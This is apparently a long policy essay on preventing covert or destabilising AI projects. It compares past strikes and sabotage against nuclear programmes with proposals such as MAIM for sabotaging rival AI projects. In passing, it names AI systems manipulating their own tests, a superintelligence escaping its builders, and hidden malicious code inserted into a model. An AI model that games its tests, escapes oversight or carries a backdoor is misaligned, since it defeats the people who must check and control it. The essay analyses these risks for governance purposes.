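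Chip denial comes late for China, which already has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate. If about a million of those are rented abroad, roughly 1.8 million remain in China, and a covert project using 100,000 would take less than 6% of them. Chip denial also delays a state less as AI methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a tenfold shortage of chips sets a state back by only about two years.

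The expected effect on the frontier is smaller still. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months, from three to six, according to a report in The Information that Parekh cites. Their estimate assumed that American companies would fully stop distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The extra months could matter a great deal if inspectors were ready to use them, but none are yet.

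Early denial also leaves less to threaten later, because Washington cannot deter China by warning that it will withhold chips it already refuses to sell. It could offer to resume sales in return for inspections, much as the 2015 Iran deal exchanged sanctions relief for limits on enrichment. China's government might not value the offer highly, since it has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. It would also remember that Washington withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018. Early denial should work far better against a smaller country with no chip industry, because that country would have to smuggle in every chip.

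### Wagman's brakes without trust

Slow penalties would have more time to work if the process started earlier. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on the development steps they would slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual growth in chip use. Developers would have to slow or pause before a model acquired the dangerous ability.

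Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that a government complies out of self-interest. Wagman does not expect perfect verification. In a simple model, cheating leaves a government worse off on average if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance may think no economic penalty is large enough, or that it will soon be too powerful for anyone to impose one.

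Some warning signs are also easier for outsiders to see than others. Satellites and sales records may reveal a sudden growth in computing power, but the other signs appear inside the laboratory. The United States and China could use the warning signs to set the pace of projects they both know about, if each lets evaluators in. To detect a hidden project, they would still have to trace chips and rely on informants.

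Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, recommends modelling enforcement on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist funding. Expert panels would judge whether states and companies meet agreed criteria. Those that did would gain trust and market access, while the rest would face rising costs. The task force changed the behaviour of many governments without a treaty, because their banks depend on foreign ones.

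The Financial Action Task Force has had less success with governments willing to live in isolation. In 2025 its blacklist consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. An AI version would have the most influence over countries that need foreign chips and cloud services, which today is nearly all of them. Its influence over China would weaken as Huawei made more chips, so Wagman's approach is more likely to work if the United States and China agree on the penalties while each still needs something from the other.

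## What sabotage and strikes did to past weapons programmes

Sanctions work slowly, so some governments have tried to stop a weapons programme by destroying part of it. They usually judge such an attack by how much it delays the date by which the target state could have a weapon. An attack also changes how much other states know about the programme, which affects their later decisions.

### The Osirak raid

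In 1976 Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel was convinced that it served a secret weapons programme and wanted to destroy it before it started up, because bombing a running reactor could cause a meltdown. Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

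The reactor was probably a smaller threat than Israel thought. It was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a bomb, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors could watch what Iraq did there. France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if Iraq had started making plutonium illegally.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and began one in secret because of it. The loss of the reactor also pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult. The new programme was very inefficient, but within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Some of his other claims proved wrong, so these figures are only a rough guide.

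Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam Hussein would eventually have turned the reactor to military use, and that thanks to Israel he had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making "our job much easier". Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route gives this view some support. If Saddam had already decided to build a bomb, the raid delayed him by years, but the Iraqi evidence points more towards him being undecided until the raid gave him a reason to build one.

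The raid also destroyed the part of Iraq's nuclear work that outsiders could see best. Iraq spread the secret programme over undeclared sites. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when they entered the Gulf War, and inspectors afterwards found more than 20. The war and those inspections ended the programme.

### Operation Desert Fox

By late 1998, UN inspectors from UNSCOM knew Iraq's missile factories well. They left on 16 December, after Iraq had stopped cooperating, and the United States and Britain began air and missile strikes that night. Over four days, the two countries attacked about 100 targets, including missile factories, air defences, command posts and the forces that protected Saddam Hussein. American commanders estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile work by one to two years. The strikes could do little to Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological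 programmes because Iraq had already given them up, though it had not convinced anyone that it had done so.

Iraq did not let inspectors return for almost four years. It had been obstructing them before the bombing, so they might have learned little if they had stayed. But without inspectors in Iraq, American agencies lacked their best source on the country when they wrote the mistaken estimate of 2002. With a few more months of even limited inspections, inspectors could have tested some of the estimate's claims much earlier.

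### Syria's hidden reactor

Syria built a reactor in the desert near Deir ez-Zor without telling the IAEA. Israel obtained photographs from inside the building in 2007, and American analysts concluded that North Korea had helped build it. They were confident that it was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a bomb. For that reason, President George W. Bush declined to attack. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007.

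Syria did not retaliate. It demolished the ruins, put up another building on the site and denied that there had ever been a reactor. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return, and the agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, though it had still not found the fuel.

Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried again, which makes this the most successful of the strikes on a nuclear programme. The strike may have ended the programme because the project depended on one building and on foreign help, and Syria had few experts of its own. Or a revival may have been prevented by the civil war, which broke out in 2011 and later left much of the area under Islamic State control. In 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, IAEA inspectors took samples at some sites linked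 to the reactor. After his fall, the new government agreed in June 2025 to open the suspected sites.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and hid the damage from the operators. Press investigations attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. IAEA inspectors saw Iran remove about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and security companies identified Stuxnet later in 2010.

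American officials told reporters that the sabotage delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics think it caused almost no delay, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Both sides could be partly right, because Iran might have expanded even faster without the sabotage. Inspectors kept their access throughout, so other governments could count the broken machines and their replacements.

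Later covert attacks did more harm to inspections. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law restricting the IAEA. The IAEA has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges since February 2021, so by 2025 it could not tell how many Iran had built and stored elsewhere. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz, and Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60%.

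### The strikes of June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel said it had newer evidence that Iran was moving towards one. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning.

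The Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June, and Israel also killed several leading nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and the buried plant at Fordow, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the attacks affected an unfinished reactor and seven facilities that held nuclear material, but not 13 others. Iran says the remaining facility, the new Isfahan plant, was also attacked, but the agency does not know exactly where it is.

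President Trump said the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. Within days, the press reported a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that they had set Iran back only a few months. The CIA's director said rebuilding would take years, and in July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years. By September, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, had calculated that nearly 22,000 centrifuges were out of action and saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at the damaged plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). After further attacks in 2026, the Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai put the delay at three to five years in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (2026).

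These estimates differ partly because some measure how long Iran would need to rebuild its enrichment industry and others measure how soon it could build a bomb. Rebuilding an industry with 20,000 centrifuges would take years, but Iran might be able to build a first bomb sooner. It had already done most of the work of enriching its 60% uranium to weapons grade, and a much smaller plant could finish the job. If Iran can recover that uranium and has enough working centrifuges at a hidden site, it could have material for a bomb within months. Turning the material into a weapon would take longer, and the loss of experienced scientists may slow that step.

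### The uranium nobody can check

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, so governments knew the size of Iran's most dangerous stock to within 2%. As the strikes started, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. No outsider has checked the stock since.

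Most of the uranium is probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western powers believe most of it survived. FDD, which supported the strikes, is less sure. Andrea Stricker writes in its *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) that nobody knows whether the uranium survived and that Iran is not believed to have recovered it. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. Such images cannot show the inside of a tunnel, and the vehicles might have been clearing rubble, strengthening the entrance or moving uranium.

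Iran may also have somewhere to rebuild. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a deep tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a possible site for making centrifuges and enriching uranium. Iran's foreign minister said in November 2025 that, because of the attacks, Iran was not enriching uranium anywhere. That may be true, but inspectors could not confirm it because they had lost access to every enrichment plant.

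### How inspectors lost access

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but European governments were already restoring the UN sanctions. In November the IAEA's Board demanded precise information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes Britain's ambassador as saying that the Board's demand was "no more than what Iran is already legally obligated to provide".

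| Period | Sites that inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| Before 13 June 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, but not the centrifuge workshops |
| July and most of August 2025 | None |
| Late August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once; none of the damaged ones |
| Since 28 February 2026 | Only the Bushehr power station |

Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so inspectors there learn almost nothing about the part of the programme that worries other governments. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, an interval based on how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. By December 2026 it had missed those checks for almost 18 months.

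Iran argues that it cannot admit inspectors while its enemies threaten to bomb the sites again. The IAEA replied in February that Iran had a duty to cooperate even if the threats continued. The agency is right about the treaty, but Iran's worry is understandable. Inspectors would record which buildings still worked and where the uranium was, and if those details leaked, an attacker could use them to choose targets.

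### The fighting of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, advising on inspections. Technical discussions were due in Vienna in the week of 2 March, but on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Their main targets were military. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. A structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor was also damaged. Visible damage to nuclear sites was much lighter than in 2025, though the agency could not visit Natanz to check.

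In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. The draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for sanctions being waived but not permanently lifted, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two countries kept striking each other. In July American intelligence analysts judged that the attacks on Iran were unlikely to soften its position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Officials and experts told Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*, that five months of war might have slowed the nuclear programme but had not stopped it.

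In September the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. China and Russia voted against and were not expected to support new penalties. Stricker treats the strikes as a success that prevented Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons. Iran has no known bomb and has lost most of its known centrifuges. But the strikes prevented a bomb only if Iran would otherwise have built one, which American intelligence had not concluded beforehand. It is also hard to call the result final while nobody can locate the uranium with confidence.

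The agency's November report drew particular attention to the Isfahan plant that inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Meanwhile, the United States and Iran had quietly resumed negotiations, and Trump called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). By 7 December the talks had stalled again. The two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's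 ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* examines cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered doing so, and finds that attacks are fairly rare. Most took place during wars already under way. The Allies attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraq in 1991. Governments also planned attacks that they did not carry out. The United States considered striking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and India considered striking Pakistan in the 1980s.

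The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tested statistically what predicted whether states attacked, or considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme between 1941 and 2000. The main predictors were recent fighting between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and very different foreign policy interests. Israel and Iraq fit this pattern in 1981, as did Israel and Iran in 2025 if their earlier exchanges of missiles and air strikes count as fighting.

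This fits the theory in RAND's *Striking First* (2006), where Karl Mueller and colleagues argue that a first strike becomes more attractive as the threat looks more certain and as the advantage over waiting grows. However, so few attacks took place that the statistical results rely on cases in which a government only considered one, and governments often keep such plans secret. They also explain when states attack rather than whether attacking works.

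### Why success is hard to judge

China, Pakistan and North Korea escaped attack and later tested nuclear weapons, while Iraq and Syria came under attack and never did. This is misleading evidence for bombing, because governments did not choose their targets at random. A country that can retaliate, or can bury and scatter its facilities, is less likely to be attacked and more likely to finish a bomb. The United States held back from attacking North Korea in 1994 partly because a war could have devastated Seoul.

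An example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that five out of ten programmes each depend entirely on one exposed building, and a strike would delay each of them by five years. The other five are dispersed and well protected, and a strike would delay each of them by one year. If governments strike four of the exposed programmes and one of the protected ones, the average delay they observe is 4.2 years. The average for all ten would have been three years, and a government planning to attack a protected programme should expect a delay of only one year.

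The bias can also make attacks look more harmful than they were, because states tend to attack their most hostile rivals, which might have built weapons anyway. If Iraq was such a rival, its secret programme in the 1980s would be evidence of Saddam's ambition, and the raid would look less harmful than it does in Braut-Hegghammer's account. Her Iraqi sources are valuable here because they bear on what Iraq intended before the attack as well as what it did later.

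Every estimate of delay compares the actual programme with how it would have developed without the attack, which nobody can observe. Several countries, including Sweden, South Korea and Libya, gave up nuclear weapons work without an attack on their facilities. If its reactor had not been struck, Syria might have done the same, or it might have run the reactor for years. Governments that order a strike have an interest in assuming the more alarming outcome.

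### Conditions that went with a lasting delay

The cases differ most in what the target state had left after the attack.

| Attack | What the state still had | Estimated delay | Inspectors' access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Scientists, money and another route to a bomb | Disputed | Declared sites only; they missed the secret programme |
| Desert Fox, 1998 | Missile engineers and much of its industry | One to two years for missiles | None for almost four years |
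| Syria, 2007 | No known second route | No known revival | One visit to the reactor site, in 2008; some related sites in 2024 |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Most of its centrifuges and the means to make more | Almost none to two years | Unchanged |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Probably most of its 60% uranium and an unknown number of centrifuges | A few months to five years | Undamaged sites, then only Bushehr |

Destroying a plant causes a shorter delay when the people who built it can build another. Syria lost a reactor early in its programme that it could not replace by itself, and no foreign supplier helped it start again. Iraq also lost a foreign reactor at an early stage, in 1981, but it had oil money and scientists who could try another method. Iran in 2025 had more than two decades of enrichment experience and could make its own equipment. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly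 argues that limited strikes may halt a programme for a time, but that attacking a state with advanced nuclear skills can make the problem worse and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

Iraq's disarmament after 1991 lasted longest of all. Bombing did part of the damage, sanctions limited what the government could buy, and defeat forced it to accept inspectors, who found sites that the pilots had missed. No such arrangement followed the strikes on Syria or Iran, whose governments kept control of the bombed sites and could decide what outsiders saw.

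This loss of knowledge makes the next decision harder. Before June 2025, foreign governments could calculate how many bombs Iran's uranium would make and expect a warning within weeks if any went missing. Now the amount of uranium enriched to 60% within Iran's reach could be anything from none to enough for ten bombs. A government that fears the worst has a stronger reason to strike again but less idea where to aim. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran cited the offer in a letter to the IAEA as a reason to worry about the confidentiality of inspections.

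## Whether to threaten or use force against an AI project

No government has openly attacked another country's data centre to stop that country from building an AI model. Arguments about whether to threaten such an attack therefore rely on deterrence theory, simulated crises and comparisons with nuclear weapons. Most of these arguments concern races in which each side knows about the other's project. Nearly every step in threatening or using force is harder when the project is covert.

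### From air strikes to mutual sabotage

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to protect an international moratorium on frontier AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a threat that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that no great power would let a rival build a system that could dominate it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

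Under MAIM, each power monitors the other's AI projects, at first by spying and later, if both agree, through inspections. Each also tells the other which activities it will not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. If one state starts a recursion, the other first covertly sabotages its training runs, then escalates to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and may finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival can back down at each step. If the threat works, neither side bids for dominance, because each expects the other to wreck the attempt.

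Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM's sabotage comes before the feared weapon exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but not encouraging, because although the strikes destroyed thousands of centrifuges, they left other governments unable to say where the most dangerous uranium was.

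### Seeing the dangerous step in time

A rival has to notice a recursion before it is complete. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's designers acknowledge. A recursion would be especially hard to see from outside, because a laboratory could start one by giving its AI systems the work its researchers used to do. It could use chips it already owns, in a building that satellites photographed years earlier, without the new foundations, substations and chip deliveries that reveal a new cluster.

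David Abecassis, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Months would be enough for a cyberattack, but only if the rival knew roughly when the recursion had begun.

Inspections could supply that knowledge, and MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds this circular. A state needs the threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections it cannot see the steps it is threatening to punish, so the threat is not credible. It could threaten something else, such as a rival's ordinary industry, until the rival opened its laboratories to inspectors. MIRI regards this as close to blackmail, and the rival would have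 good reason to resist it.

Threatening to sabotage AI projects also gives states, including peaceful ones, a reason to hide their projects and bury their computers. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that fortifies its data centres and rejects transparency would reveal its hostile intentions, which would justify a stronger response. But fortification would be weak evidence of hostility if peaceful states had reason to fortify too, just as refusing inspectors is weak evidence when many innocent states would refuse.

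### Vague red lines

The other main difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. AI systems already do some of AI researchers' work, and their share can grow a little each month without any single increase justifying an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. New models also tend to improve at many tasks together, so a laboratory that wants a better programming assistant may unintentionally build one that is also better at AI research. The developers may not know how capable the model is until after training, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less.

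Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but is probably more careful because of the risk.

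These examples show that a state can be vague about how it will respond. They are less helpful when nobody can tell whether the other side has done the forbidden thing. Everyone would notice if the American grid failed, and radar can track a Russian jet, but a laboratory may move from AI-assisted to fully automated research without any comparably visible event.

MIRI would therefore put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors can count chips, and a state that had crossed such a line would still be some way from superintelligence. But the rule would also stop a great deal of useful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues put their line so late because they want to deter only the destabilising projects and let other development continue.

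### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that today's projects are vulnerable. Frontier development depends on huge, hot data centres, a fragile chip supply chain, and companies whose security they consider remarkably lax. Protecting these would take years and divert money from research. They doubt that a developer could easily move such large sites underground. Teague and colleagues were less sure of this in their seabed study, since they considered mines and caverns a plausible place for a hidden cluster.

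Damage to a project may only delay it. Developers monitor a training run closely and save copies of the weights, so after a cyberattack they can return to the last good copy. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, reached about 11% of the centrifuges it might have damaged. An attack on AI chips would have to spread across different machines and operators before somebody turned off the power. In the simulated crises that MIRI's analyst observed, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either.

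Physical attacks could do more damage, but the number of targets makes them difficult. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A single hidden cluster would be an easier target if its location were known, but its owner might already have copied the model weights to another country.

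The effects of sabotage can outlast the repairs. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the US armed forces might then hesitate to rely on the model. Losing scarce chips would also matter, so sabotage has a better chance of working against a country that cannot replace its hardware than against the United States.

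Whether partial success is enough to deter is a separate question. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which gives up its project in response to a threat loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. A little algebra shows what follows. Let V be the value of the finished project to its owner, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and D any further damage the attack does. Stopping voluntarily leaves the owner with nothing. Carrying on is worth, on average:

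(1 − s) × V − D

The threat deters only if the further damage, D, is greater than (1 − s) × V, where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds and V is the value of the project. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, the further damage must exceed a fifth of the project's value. For a government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance, a fifth of that value is still enormous, so the attacker would have to threaten cities, industry or armed forces as well as computers. MIRI similarly concludes that MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, but may have to become deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

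Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival carries on, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would learn from each attack how seriously others took the matter. These effects would benefit a government that wants a slower race, but they fall well short of an assurance that nobody will build the system.

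### Whether threats would bring on a war

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which are whether a state could still retaliate, whether its attack would succeed, and whether anyone might lose control of the weapon.

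Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a policy of sabotage does not depend on retaliation and should not be judged by its standards. They say fear of sabotage can restrain a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. That is reasonable by itself but conflicts with another part of their defence, in which the first acts of sabotage are meant to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. A government that blames a failed training run on faulty cooling will not know it has been warned, and one that blames the wrong country will think the warning came from there, which is dangerous.

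Sabotage could also provoke the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider this before attacking an American data centre, and might decide that American superintelligence was the smaller risk. Mazarr, writing with two RAND colleagues, had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoid intensity. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when neither superpower could gain by striking first because the other's nuclear forces would survive to strike back. Under MAIM, whoever acts first has the advantage, since a state that completes its superintelligence may be able to block any later attack.

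Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, and that agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. I find this persuasive as a defense of secret contingency planning, but less so as a defense of public threats. A government that has announced a red line will look weak if it then fails to act, so it may attack on evidence it would otherwise have thought too thin.

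Delaney separates whether MAIM will happen from whether governments should want it. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same estimates imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China causes such a delay and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgements, but by his estimates two in five such operations would fail to bring restraint, and some of those could lead to a much larger war.

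### RAND's alternative: riding out the transition

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine the promise with better intelligence, continued investment so that neither falls far behind, and above all resilience, which means dispersing and hardening data centres and preparing the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to affect some fields much sooner than others. If he is right, no single moment would give one country complete control or justify a preventive war.

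*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a related plan for the United States. The country would develop defences against a rival's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces and make its own AI industry harder to disable. The plan's priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many choices open as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it.

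The two schools give opposite advice about data centres. MAIM's supporters want both countries' projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and they regard heavy fortification as a possible escalation. Delaney suggests that they should also oppose the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what a laboratory is doing and disrupt it without missiles. RAND's writers advise hiding and dispersing computers so that an attack looks hopeless. If both powers did this, each would be more confident that its own industry could survive but would know less about what the other was building. A treaty that relied on counting chips would then be much harder to enforce.

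Resilience can protect a country against a rival's cyberweapons or drones, but it offers little protection against a superintelligence that escapes its builders and can defeat any defence, which is the outcome MIRI expects. Mazarr's strategy therefore depends on his forecast of gradual progress, and he accepts that a single sharp threshold could change his conclusions.

### What might lead a government to attack

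In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when such a race might lead to preventive war. They consider how large, fast and lasting a shift in power leaders expect, how well the available forms of attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They apply these four variables to three scenarios. They judge the absolute probability of war to be low, but find an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

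That second finding contradicts the usual picture of a desperate laggard striking the leader. A likely reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology is worth and may have better means of attack, while a laggard is uncertain about both. The finding also complicates enforcement. If the United States reached AGI first and then bombed a hidden Chinese cluster, it might sincerely believe it was preventing a catastrophe, but other countries would see a state protecting its monopoly.

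The risk that a state will use force depends as much on its leaders' beliefs about AI as on the technology. Burdette and Demelash find the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also think the first state to build it will keep its lead. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that warning leaders about the power of AI may therefore make them more careful with their own projects but more willing to attack somebody else's. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

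RAND has also observed how people respond to such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of *Two Moonshots*, an exercise in which participants met under a simulated National Security Advisor to advise the American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company told the government that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct support.

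The participants' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, and they thought the government would have to bypass its normal procedures to act in time. This is worrying because those procedures are where analysts would challenge a mistaken claim about a covert project. The exercise cannot show how China would have reacted, because all the participants were advising an American president.

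In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes of how AGI could affect competition with China. The study recommends that the US government use a simulated crisis to rehearse deciding when and how it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Press accounts that described this as a call for strikes went too far. Intervention doesn't have to mean bombing, and an exercise may well show that intervention would fail. Finding that out beforehand is one of the best reasons to hold the exercise.

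Stokes also gives further reasons for caution, arguing that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would still have to turn it into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He recommends that the United States put AGI on the agenda of its talks with China and develop a technical system to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. If China succeeds first, he wants the United States to be ready to copy or steal the technology. Theft would narrow the gap without destroying anything, but for someone who fears losing control of AGI, it would create a second dangerous project.

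China's view is harder to establish, and much of the evidence is American analysis. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert to the danger as American ones. If China is more sceptical, it is less likely to attack an American project, and also less likely to understand why the United States would treat a Chinese one as a cause for war. Xinhua's condemnation of the 2026 strike on Iran's leader suggests how China would describe an American attack.

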